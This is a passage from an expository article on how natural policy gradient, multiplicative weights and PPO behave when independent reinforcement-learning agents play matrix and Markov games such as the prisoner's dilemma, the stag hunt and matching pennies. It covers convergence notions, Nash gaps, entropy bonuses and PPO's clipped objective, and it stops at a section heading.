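# Natural policy gradient and PPO as learning rules for self-interested agents in games

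## Games, independent learners and what convergence means

In reinforcement learning, a program, called an agent, takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to make larger rewards more likely. Natural policy gradient and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are two methods for making these adjustments. Their designers had in mind a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. Game theory instead considers several parties acting at once, where each one's reward depends on what the others do. When every party runs a reinforcement-learning update on its own reward, the updates affect one another. The joint behaviour may settle on an outcome that suits everyone or one that suits nobody, or it may cycle forever or move chaotically.

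### Three small games

The simplest setting is the normal-form game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of agents, a finite set of actions for each agent, and a reward function for each agent that depends on the actions of all agents. Each agent chooses a probability for each of its actions, all agents draw their actions simultaneously, each receives its reward, and the game ends. With two agents, the rewards fit into a table, which is why the game is also called a matrix game. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the reward for the agent choosing the row, and the second is the reward for the agent choosing the column.

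| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters must work together to bring down a stag, while either can catch a hare alone. In matching pennies, the row agent wins if the coins match and the column agent wins if they differ. One agent's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

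A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. (In a one-shot game, a policy is just the list of action probabilities.) We can test for one by computing each agent's best reply to the others' fixed policies and checking whether it earns more than the agent's current policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because defecting pays 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The stag hunt has two equilibria without randomness, one where both agents hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. It has a third in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4. Hunting stag then earns 4 × 3/4 = 3 on average, the same as hunting hare, so neither agent can do better by changing. Matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomness, since the loser would always do better by switching.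 Its only equilibrium is for both agents to play heads half the time.

*Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) shows that two subtractions are enough to classify nearly every symmetric game with two agents and two actions. Each gives the payoff advantage of the first action over the second, one for when the other agent plays the first action and one for when it plays the second. For cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the advantages are −2 and −1. Both are negative, so defection is the only equilibrium. For stag in the stag hunt, they are +1 and −3, and a positive advantage followed by a negative one always gives two pure equilibria with a mixed one between them.

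The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies is from a Nash equilibrium, as the most that any one agent could gain by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has a gap of 2. If both agents in the stag hunt choose at random with equal probability, each earns 2.5 on average but could earn 3 by always choosing hare, so the gap is 0.5. Work on zero-sum games often uses the duality gap, which is the sum of the two agents' possible gains. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) use it to measure progress in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*.

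### Dilemmas, repetition and grids

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both social dilemmas, games in which individually rewarding choices leave everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines these games by inequalities between four rewards. Here $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting on a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. A social dilemma requires $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, along with at least one motive to defect, greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. The stag hunt, where defecting means hunting hare, has only fear. Nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting stag, but hunting stag alone yields no reward.

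Agents may also play the same table many times, in a repeated game. A policy can then depend on earlier rounds, as with tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move. The set of equilibria can become much larger. Albrecht and colleagues cite the "folk theorems" of game theory, under which, roughly, sufficiently far-sighted agents can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each agent at least what it could secure against hostile opponents.

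A Markov game adds a state, such as the positions of the agents and of the objects around them. The agents' joint action in the current state determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A matrix game is the special case with one state. Grid worlds are Markov games on a board of squares. In the grid worlds of Leibo and colleagues, an agent sees a window of 16 by 21 squares, mostly ahead of it, and at each step moves in one of four directions, turns left or right, fires a beam or stands still. The labels "cooperate" and "defect" apply there to whole policies rather than single actions, and the experimenter has to decide which policies count as which.

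### Policies, values and the policy gradient

In a Markov game a policy $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward,

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{i,t} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value depends on $\pi$, everybody's policies together, and not only on agent $i$'s own. The advantage $A_i(s,a)$ is how much better it is to take action $a$ now, and follow the policy afterwards, than to follow the policy from the start.

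Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time. Cooperating then earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so the policy earns 2.25 on average. The advantage is +0.75 for defecting and −0.75 for cooperating.

A policy gradient method stores the policy as adjustable parameters $\theta$ and moves them in the direction that raises expected reward: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta V$. The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate. The difficulty is that changing a policy also changes which states the agent visits, in a way the agent cannot compute without knowing the environment's rules. The policy gradient theorem gets round this:

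$$\nabla_\theta V \propto \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

The average runs over states and actions that the current policy itself produces, so an agent can estimate it by playing. Each action taken becomes more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. The estimates are noisy, since every reward depends on chance draws by the environment and by all the agents. (Albrecht and colleagues state the theorem with the action's full expected return. Subtracting the policy's average return leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the noise.)

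The parameters are usually preferences, one number per action, which a softmax turns into probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing by the sum. In a one-shot game, the gradient on an action's preference is the action's probability times its advantage. In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for defecting and −0.375 for cooperating. One step along the exact gradient with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of defecting from 0.50 to about 0.68.

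### Independent learners and the moving environment

The other agent has meanwhile made the same calculation and taken the same step. It now cooperates with probability 0.32, so cooperating against it earns 0.96 instead of 1.5, and defecting earns 2.28 instead of 3. The data each agent collected in the previous round therefore no longer describes the game it faces.

This is the situation of independent learners: agents that each update on their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. Formally, if the game moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$, where $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions, then agent $i$ experiences

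$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s).$$

The rules $P$ stay fixed, but $P_i$ averages over the policies $\pi_j$, so it changes every time they are updated. Rewards are averaged in the same way, so they change too. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

In the prisoner's dilemma, changes in the other player's policy are fairly harmless because defecting stays the better action throughout. In the stag hunt, they can change which action is better. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 0.8, hunting stag earns 3.2, which is more than hunting hare earns. If that probability drifts to 0.6, hunting stag earns 2.4, which is less than hunting hare earns.

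Proofs that a single-agent method converges generally assume a stationary environment, an assumption that fails when the other agents are also learning. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, though they often perform acceptably in practice. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), a study that included PPO, describes the practical symptom as slow adaptation to the other agents' changing policies. Independent learning is still attractive because each agent needs only its own observations and rewards and never has to reason about joint actions, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

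### Four things "it converges" can mean

Papers on learning in games use the word for at least four different claims:

- The current policies approach a fixed point, $\pi^{t} \to \pi^{*}$. This is last-iterate convergence.
- The average of the policies over time, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi^{t}$, approaches a fixed point.
- The Nash gap of the current policies shrinks to zero.
- The rewards stop changing.

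If the current policies approach a Nash equilibrium, the other kinds of convergence follow. The reverse rarely holds, and even settled policies need not be at an equilibrium. Two softmax learners that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with probability almost exactly 1 will barely move, because the gradient is multiplied by the probability of defecting, which is almost zero. Their policies look settled and their rewards stay at 3, but the Nash gap is close to 2.

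Flat reward curves are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. They are also the most common, because nobody can compute the best reply exactly in a large game. Albrecht and colleagues warn that returns can level off while the policies satisfy none of the formal definitions of convergence.

When the Nash gap is small, no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone, but the policies and payoffs need not be near those of an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium pays each agent 100. Another outcome in that game pays each agent 1 and has a gap of just 1, which would stay the same if the 100 were raised to a million.

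The difference between the current policies and their average is easiest to see in matching pennies. Let $\alpha$ be the row agent's probability of heads and $\beta$ the column agent's. The row agent expects $(2\alpha - 1)(2\beta - 1)$ and the column agent expects the negative of that. If each follows the gradient of its own reward in very small steps, then

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 4\beta - 2, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = 2 - 4\alpha.$$

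The agents start at $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.5$. The row agent plays heads too often, so the column agent shifts towards tails to avoid a match. That makes tails better for the row agent, which follows, and the column agent then shifts back towards heads. The pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ moves around a circle of radius 0.3 centred on the equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5) and never gets closer. Averaged over each full lap, the policy is exactly the equilibrium and the reward is exactly the equilibrium's reward of zero, but the Nash gap never falls below 0.40.

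Other learning rules behave like small-step gradient ascent here. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a broad family of rules in continuous time, including the continuous form of multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its payoff and then renormalises. They proved that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that mixes all the actions, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, while its time average converges to equilibrium. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) recounts a 2018 result of Bailey and Piliouras that, with steps of finite size, multiplicative weights drifts away from such an equilibrium, towards policies with almost no randomness.

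Convergence of the average policy is enough for computing an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. It usually isn't enough for predicting what trained agents will do, because a training run normally leaves behind its last policy. The guarantee is also weaker outside zero-sum games. Under the standard rules with guarantees on average performance, the frequencies of joint actions over the run converge only to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, the agents' actions may be correlated, and no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point to an example in which a coarse correlated equilibrium consists entirely of actions that no sensible player would choose.

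### Reaching an equilibrium and reaching a good one

None of the four claims implies that the outcome is good for the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, even the strongest form of convergence to the Nash equilibrium leaves each agent with 1 when both could have had 3. The game has only one equilibrium, so the only question is whether the learners reach it.

In the stag hunt, both pure equilibria have a Nash gap of zero, but each agent's payoff is 4 when both hunt stag and 3 when both hunt hare. An agent gains by moving towards stag only when its partner hunts stag with probability above 3/4. If both agents start above that threshold, their moves towards stag reinforce each other, and if both start below it, they converge to hare. If the two starting probabilities were drawn independently and uniformly at random, both would fall below the threshold with probability 9/16 and above it with probability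 1/16. Softmax agents typically start near even odds, well inside hare's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting policies from which learning converges to hare.

Theorems reflect this split. Wang and colleagues proved that, with a suitable learning rate, multiplicative weights converges in the last iterate in essentially every symmetric two-action game. When a game has several equilibria, the starting point affects which one it reaches. In *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021) proved last-iterate convergence for a class of Markov games in which one shared function tracks every agent's gain from deviating. They say the main obstacle in the proof is that different starting policies can lead to end points with different values.

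In the remaining 6 of 16 cases, one hunter starts above 3/4 and the other below. The higher starter becomes less likely to choose stag because its partner is below 3/4, while the lower starter becomes more likely to choose it because its partner is above 3/4. The outcome can depend on which of them changes faster. So for any learning rule and any game, there are three questions: whether learning settles, where it settles, and, if several end points are possible, what decides between them.

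## How natural policy gradient updates a player in a matrix game

An ordinary policy gradient moves a player's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. That direction depends on how we measure the length of a step. Natural policy gradient measures it by how much the player's behaviour changes, not by how much the parameters change. In a matrix game, the update adds the learning rate times each action's advantage to that action's preference.

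### Deriving the update

Take one player (the game theorist's word for an agent) and hold the other players' policies fixed for the moment. Let $r(a)$ be the average payoff of action $a$ against them. As before, the policy is a softmax of one preference, or logit, $\theta_a$ per action:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

Its expected reward is $V = \sum_a \pi(a) r(a)$, and the advantage of an action is $A(a) = r(a) - V$. Raising one logit raises the probability of that action and lowers all the others:

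$$\frac{\partial \pi(b)}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(b)\left(\mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a)\right).$$

If we multiply by $r(b)$ and sum over $b$, we get the ordinary gradient,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,(r(a) - V) = \pi(a)\,A(a).$$

Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, objected that this direction is steepest only if the squared length of a step is the sum of the squared changes in the parameters, and nothing about the problem justifies that choice. Equal changes in a logit can have very unequal effects. Adding 1 to the logit for cooperating takes a player from 50% cooperation to 73%, but it takes a player at 99% only to 99.6%. Kakade's alternative was to measure steps with the Fisher information matrix,

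$$F = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)^{\top}\right].$$

For a small change $d\theta$, the quantity $d\theta^{\top} F\, d\theta$ is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $F$ is invertible, the steepest direction under this measure is $F^{-1}\nabla V$.

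For a softmax policy, Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence*, work the matrix out entry by entry and get $F = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^{\top}$. With two actions of probability $p$ and $1-p$, that is

$$F = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ has no inverse, because adding the same number to both logits leaves the policy unchanged and $F$ therefore maps any vector with equal entries to zero. The method uses the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse $F^{\dagger}$ instead. Here, $w = F^{\dagger} \nabla V$ is the shortest vector that solves $Fw = \nabla V$.

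We can find the solutions by hand. Entry $a$ of $Fw$ is $\pi(a)\left(w_a - \sum_b \pi(b) w_b\right)$. Try $w = A$. Advantages average to zero under the policy, so the entry becomes $\pi(a)A(a)$, which is exactly the gradient. Adding any constant to every entry of $A$ gives another solution. The shortest one is each payoff minus the plain, unweighted mean of the payoffs, and Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, state the update in that exact form. The softmax ignores constants, so most papers write

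$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta A(a).$$

The pseudo-inverse has cancelled the factor $\pi(a)$, which is the whole difference between this rule and the ordinary gradient.

When several players update by natural policy gradient at once, each needs only its own probabilities and payoffs. Fox and colleagues show that the Fisher matrix of the joint policy is block-diagonal, with one block per player, because the players draw their actions independently.

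In a Markov game the same rule applies in every state, with $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $\eta$. The ordinary gradient is also scaled by how often the player visits the state, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the pseudo-inverse cancels this factor too. Kakade showed how this factor can slow learning in a single-agent problem with two states, where staying in the first gives a reward of 1 per step and staying in the second gives 2. With the ordinary gradient, the agent first learned to stay in the first state, so it visited the second less and less and learned about it more and more slowly. The share of time in the better state fell from 0.2 to about $10^{-7}$ before learning recovered. With the natural gradient, the agent reached the best policy about ten million times sooner.

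### Multiplicative weights and the replicator equation

To see what the rule does to probabilities, exponentiate both sides and renormalise:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\pi_t(a)\, e^{\eta A_t(a)}}{\sum_b \pi_t(b)\, e^{\eta A_t(b)}} = \frac{\pi_t(a)\, e^{\eta r_t(a)}}{\sum_b \pi_t(b)\, e^{\eta r_t(b)}}.$$

The second equality holds because $V$ is the same for every action and cancels. This update is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge in online learning. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) states the equivalence in the second form, using an action's full value instead of its advantage.

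In the earlier example, where both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 3. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are $0.5\,e^{0.15} = 0.581$ for cooperating and $0.5\,e^{0.3} = 0.675$ for defecting. Dividing the first by their sum gives a new cooperation probability of 0.463.

Applying the formula repeatedly shows what such a player retains of its history:

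$$\pi_T(a) \propto \pi_0(a) \exp\left(\eta \sum_{t<T} r_t(a)\right).$$

The player's current policy depends only on its initial policy and a running total of what each action would have earned. The order of the payoffs therefore doesn't matter, and the player keeps no record of who did what in which round.

For small $\eta$ we can replace $e^{\eta A}$ by $1 + \eta A$. The probability of each action then changes by about $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$ per update. If we count $1/\eta$ updates as one unit of time and let $\eta$ shrink to zero, the result is a differential equation,

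$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\left[r(a) - V\right].$$

Evolutionary game theorists know this as the replicator equation. They use it to describe a large population in which each individual plays one fixed action and reproduces according to its payoff, so actions that earn more than the population average become more common. Kakade's paper contains the same first-order formula for the change in an action's probability, derived without reference to games.

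In the prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation probabilities $p$ for this player and $q$ for the other, the equation becomes $dp/dt = -p(1-p)(1+q)$. The right-hand side is negative whenever $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so cooperation declines. At $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ it is zero, so $p$ doesn't change. Fox and colleagues note that at a fixed point of multiplicative weights, every action has either zero probability or zero advantage. Mutual cooperation with probability exactly 1 meets this condition, even though it isn't a Nash equilibrium. A softmax player never starts there because it gives every action a positive probability.

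In the stag hunt, the direction of the update depends on how often the partner hunts stag. At a learning rate of 0.1, the logit for stag minus the logit for hare changes by $0.1\,(4q-3)$ per update, where $q$ is the partner's probability of hunting stag. The change is −0.1 if the partner hunts stag 50% of the time and +0.02 if the partner does so 80% of the time.

Other learning rules also compare each action's payoff with an average. *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) puts several of them into one notation for two-player, two-action games. Cross learning, an early rule for learning from rewards, follows the replicator equation exactly in the limit of small steps. A form of Q-learning, in which the player estimates the value of each action and usually picks the better one, follows it with an extra term for exploration. Gradient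 ascent on the probabilities themselves, without a softmax, uses an average that weights all actions equally, whereas the replicator equation weights them by how often the player chooses them.

### Where the ordinary gradient slows down

For two actions it is easiest to follow the logit gap, $\theta_C - \theta_D = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is 0 at 50% cooperation and about 4.6 at 99%. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns $3q$ and defecting earns $1 + 4q$, so the payoff difference is $-(1+q)$. The two rules change the gap by

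$$\text{natural: } -\eta(1+q), \qquad \text{ordinary: } -2\eta\, p(1-p)(1+q).$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and both players at the same starting point, one update does the following:

| Starting cooperation | Rule | Change in logit gap | Cooperation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Natural | −0.150 | 46.3% |
| 50% | Ordinary | −0.075 | 48.1% |
| 99% | Natural | −0.199 | 98.8% |
| 99% | Ordinary | −0.004 | 99.0% |

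When a player cooperates with probability 50%, the natural step is twice the ordinary one. At 99%, it is about fifty times as large. The natural step is larger at 99% than at 50% because a player gains more by defecting against a more cooperative partner, while the ordinary step shrinks nearly to zero with $p(1-p)$. Two natural-gradient players that start at 99% take 25 updates to fall below 50%. Two ordinary-gradient players take about 280, or about 140 if we double their learning rate to match the natural rule at 50%. Starting from 99.9% with equal learning rates, the natural-gradient players take 37 updates and the ordinary-gradient players take roughly 2,500.

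When a player cooperates with probability 99%, one natural gradient update lowers that probability by only about 0.2 percentage points, because the softmax is flat there. But the logit gap keeps closing at a steady rate, so the time needed to close it grows only with the logarithm of how extreme the starting policy is. With the ordinary gradient, that time grows in proportion to $1/(1-p)$.

With three or more actions, the two rules can also favour different actions. Suppose three actions pay 0, 1 and 2, and the player chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The average payoff is 0.55, so the second and third actions have advantages of 0.45 and 1.45. The natural gradient raises the third action's logit more than three times as fast as the second's. The ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, giving 0.20 for the second action and 0.07 for the third,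 so it raises the second action's logit faster. Kakade proved more generally that, for a family of policies that includes the softmax, an extremely long natural step puts all the probability on the best action, while an extremely long ordinary step guarantees only an action that is better than average.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that, for a single agent in a fixed environment, the ordinary softmax gradient eventually reaches the optimum, given a small enough learning rate and a starting distribution that covers every state. In a game, the other players may change which action is best before the player converges. A player that has become nearly deterministic then has to shift probability to an action it almost never plays.

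*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) includes a small test of this in matching pennies. The player that wins on a match faces a scripted opponent, which plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The player's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single action in hindsight. The regret of multiplicative weights stayed nearly constant as the number of rounds $T$ increased, while that of the ordinary softmax gradient grew roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, even with its learning rate tuned separately for each $T$. When the researchers added a third action that always loses, the regret of the ordinary gradient grew in proportion to $T$. When the opponent switches, the player is choosing heads almost always, so tails has a tiny probability and its logit barely rises. The third action now does no worse than heads, so its logit barely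 falls, and it takes up probability that should go to tails.

### Carrying the rule over to neural networks

The derivation so far assumes a separate logit for every action. A neural network computes its logits $y(a)$ from weights $w$ that all actions and states share, so the Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight. Inverting this matrix takes a lot of computation for a large network.

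Neural Replicator Dynamics, or NeuRD, gets most of the effect with a change to one line of code. When the ordinary gradient takes all the actions in a state into account, its update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_a A(a)\, \nabla_w \pi(a),$$

and NeuRD replaces the probability with the logit:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_a A(a)\, \nabla_w y(a).$$

Skipping the derivative of the softmax removes the factor $\pi(a)$. If the weights are one logit per action, $\nabla_w y(a)$ picks out the logit for $a$, and the update is $\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta A(a)$. Hennes and colleagues prove that, with a neural network, NeuRD amounts to a natural gradient at the softmax output and an ordinary gradient through the rest of the network. This approximates the full natural gradient, because changing the weights for one state can still change the policy in another.

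The NeuRD experiments used zero-sum games whose rewards changed during training. In a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 1,000 iterations, NeuRD's average policy moved towards the new equilibrium in each phase, while the ordinary gradient's average policy stopped improving. The researchers also trained small networks on two simplified poker games and a bidding game, with 40 random initialisations for each method, and reversed the sign of all rewards at intervals. NeuRD approached equilibrium faster in all three games and ended closer to it.

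That is good evidence that the factor $\pi(a)$ causes trouble when the best action keeps changing. But removing the factor doesn't necessarily make outcomes better for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, faster adaptation makes mutual cooperation collapse in 25 updates instead of 280.

### When the policy settles and the parameters do not

A softmax policy approaches a deterministic one only if the gap between its logits grows without limit. In the prisoner's dilemma with a learning rate of 0.1, the natural gradient shifts the logit gap toward defection by at least 0.1 at every update, so the policy converges to defection while the parameters diverge. Hennes and colleagues address this by freezing logits that pass a chosen threshold.

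Pattathil and colleagues show that parameters can diverge even when the limiting policy is properly mixed. Their example has in effect a single player, who chooses between two actions with payoffs of −2 and −3 and gets a bonus for randomness. The best policy plays the first action about 73% of the time, and the natural gradient converges to it. But in the form of the update that they analyse, both logits also drift by the same amount at every step. This drift doesn't change the policy unless someone caps the logits, as programmers often do for numerical safety. With a cap at 80, both logits end up at the cap, so the policy plays each action half the time.

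The logits drift because of the arbitrary constant from the derivation. Pattathil and colleagues add the gradient with respect to the probabilities directly to the logits, without subtracting its mean. The exact pseudo-inverse subtracts the mean, which keeps the sum of the logits fixed, and the parameters do converge in the single-player problem of Wang, Shan and colleagues. Pattathil and colleagues fix their version by dropping the common term that causes the drift, after which the logits settle at −2 and −3. All of these updates produce the same sequence of policies if there is one logit per action and nothing caps the logits. The drift can therefore be removed without changing the policies, whereas the divergence in the prisoner's dilemma is unavoidable for any softmax player that learns to defect with certainty.

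### Adding a bonus for randomness

The usual way to keep a policy's probabilities away from 0 and 1 is to reward the player for the policy's entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The player then maximises $V + \tau H(\pi)$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how much entropy counts relative to $V$.

The derivative of this objective with respect to $\pi(a)$ is $r(a) - \tau \log \pi(a) - \tau$. The last term is the same for every action and drops out. So the derivation goes through as before with $r(a) - \tau\log\pi(a)$ in place of the payoff, which gives rare actions a bonus that grows as they become rarer. The result is the update that Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, study:

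$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \pi_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\, e^{\eta r_t(a)}.$$

Each update first shrinks the gap between two actions' logits by a fraction $\eta\tau$, then adds the learning rate times the difference in their payoffs. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability 99%, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, each player's gap falls by 0.66 in one update, of which 0.46 comes from the entropy bonus and 0.20 from the payoffs.

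To find where the update comes to rest, set $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t = \pi$. Dividing both sides by $\pi^{1-\eta\tau}$ leaves $\pi(a)^{\eta\tau} \propto e^{\eta r(a)}$, and raising both sides to the power $1/(\eta\tau)$ gives

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{r(a)/\tau}.$$

The learning rate cancels, so it doesn't affect the resting points. Since $r(a)$ depends on the other players' policies, the condition has to hold for all players at once. A set of policies that satisfies it is a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player chooses better actions more often but never drops the worse ones entirely, and no player can improve their payoff plus entropy bonus by deviating alone. Cen and colleagues also interpret each update as a blend of the current policy and the response $e^{r_t(a)/\tau}$ to the others' current play, with weight $\eta\tau$ on the response. They prove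 convergence to such an equilibrium in potential games when the learning rate is small enough. The Q-learning variant in the comparison by Kaisers and colleagues has the same resting points.

In the prisoner's dilemma the condition for two identical players is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1+p)/\tau}}.$$

At temperature 1 the solution is $p \approx 0.227$, so about 23% of actions are cooperative. Each player earns about 1.63 on average, more than the 1 from mutual defection. This cooperation comes from the randomness that the entropy bonus rewards, not from reciprocity. At the same temperature, a player would settle at 27% cooperation against someone who always defects and 12% against someone who always cooperates. It cooperates less with a more cooperative partner because it gains more by defecting against one. A player would gain about 0.28 by switching to pure defection, so the Nash gap is well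 above zero. The cooperation disappears as the temperature falls, to 10% at temperature 0.5 and about 0.005% at temperature 0.1. An experimenter who sees some cooperation in a trained policy therefore has to check the size of the entropy bonus relative to the payoffs before attributing the cooperation to anything else.

In the stag hunt, the bonus can remove the better outcome. In one quantal response equilibrium at temperature 0.25, both players hunt stag about 97% of the time, and in another they almost always hunt hare. At temperature 1, in the only equilibrium, both players hunt stag 6% of the time. With that much randomness, neither player hunts stag reliably enough to make it worthwhile for the other.

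### Estimating the update from play

These calculations assume the player knows the average payoff of every action, but an independent learner usually sees only the payoff of the action it took. Wang, Shan and colleagues write out the natural gradient for this case. The estimate for the chosen action is its reward divided by its probability, and the estimate for every other action is zero. These estimates are correct on average.

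Individual sampled updates can be far from the exact update. Suppose two players each cooperate with 99% probability and the learning rate is 0.1. In about 98 rounds out of 100 both cooperate, and the sampled update moves a player's logit gap by 0.3 towards cooperation, which is the wrong direction. In about one round out of 100 the player defects on a cooperator and receives 5. The update divides this payoff by 0.01, the probability of defecting, and multiplies it by the learning rate, which moves the gap by 50 towards defection. The average update is the correct −0.199. Subtracting the player's average payoff from the reward before dividing shrinks the large jump to about 20, which still makes cooperation practically impossible from then on.

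The ordinary gradient moves the gap by only about 1 after the same defection, because its factor $\pi(a)$ cancels the division. This factor makes the ordinary gradient slow to leave a nearly deterministic policy, but it also prevents rare, very large updates. A practical version of the natural gradient has to average over many rounds and limit how far one update can move the policy, and PPO tries to do both.

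## How PPO updates a player, and where it departs from natural policy gradient

PPO limits an update by taking the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removing the incentive to move that ratio beyond a set range. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a simpler alternative to trust region policy optimisation, which needs second-order calculations to enforce a hard limit on how far the new policy can diverge from the old one. PPO needs only ordinary gradients, so it keeps some of the slowness that the natural gradient removes.

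### One iteration

The player first plays a batch of rounds with its current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and records each state, action and reward. A second learned function, the critic, estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state. PPO computes how much better each step turned out than the critic predicted, and adds up these errors with decreasing weights to estimate the advantage:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

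The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on later rewards rather than on the critic. A one-shot game has no next state, so the critic is a single number $V$ and the estimate is $r - V$.

Next comes the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, which equals 1 before the policy has moved. PPO maximises the clipped objective

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\right)\right],$$

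where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The minimum makes the rule one-sided. If a good action has become less likely, perhaps because of another sample in the batch, its gradient stays in force however far the ratio has fallen.

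The full objective also subtracts the critic's squared prediction error and adds an entropy bonus $c\,H(\pi_\theta)$. The player maximizes it by gradient ascent, making several passes, or epochs, over the same batch, usually in small random portions called minibatches. After the last pass, the player discards the batch and collects another with the new policy.

### A clipped update in the prisoner's dilemma

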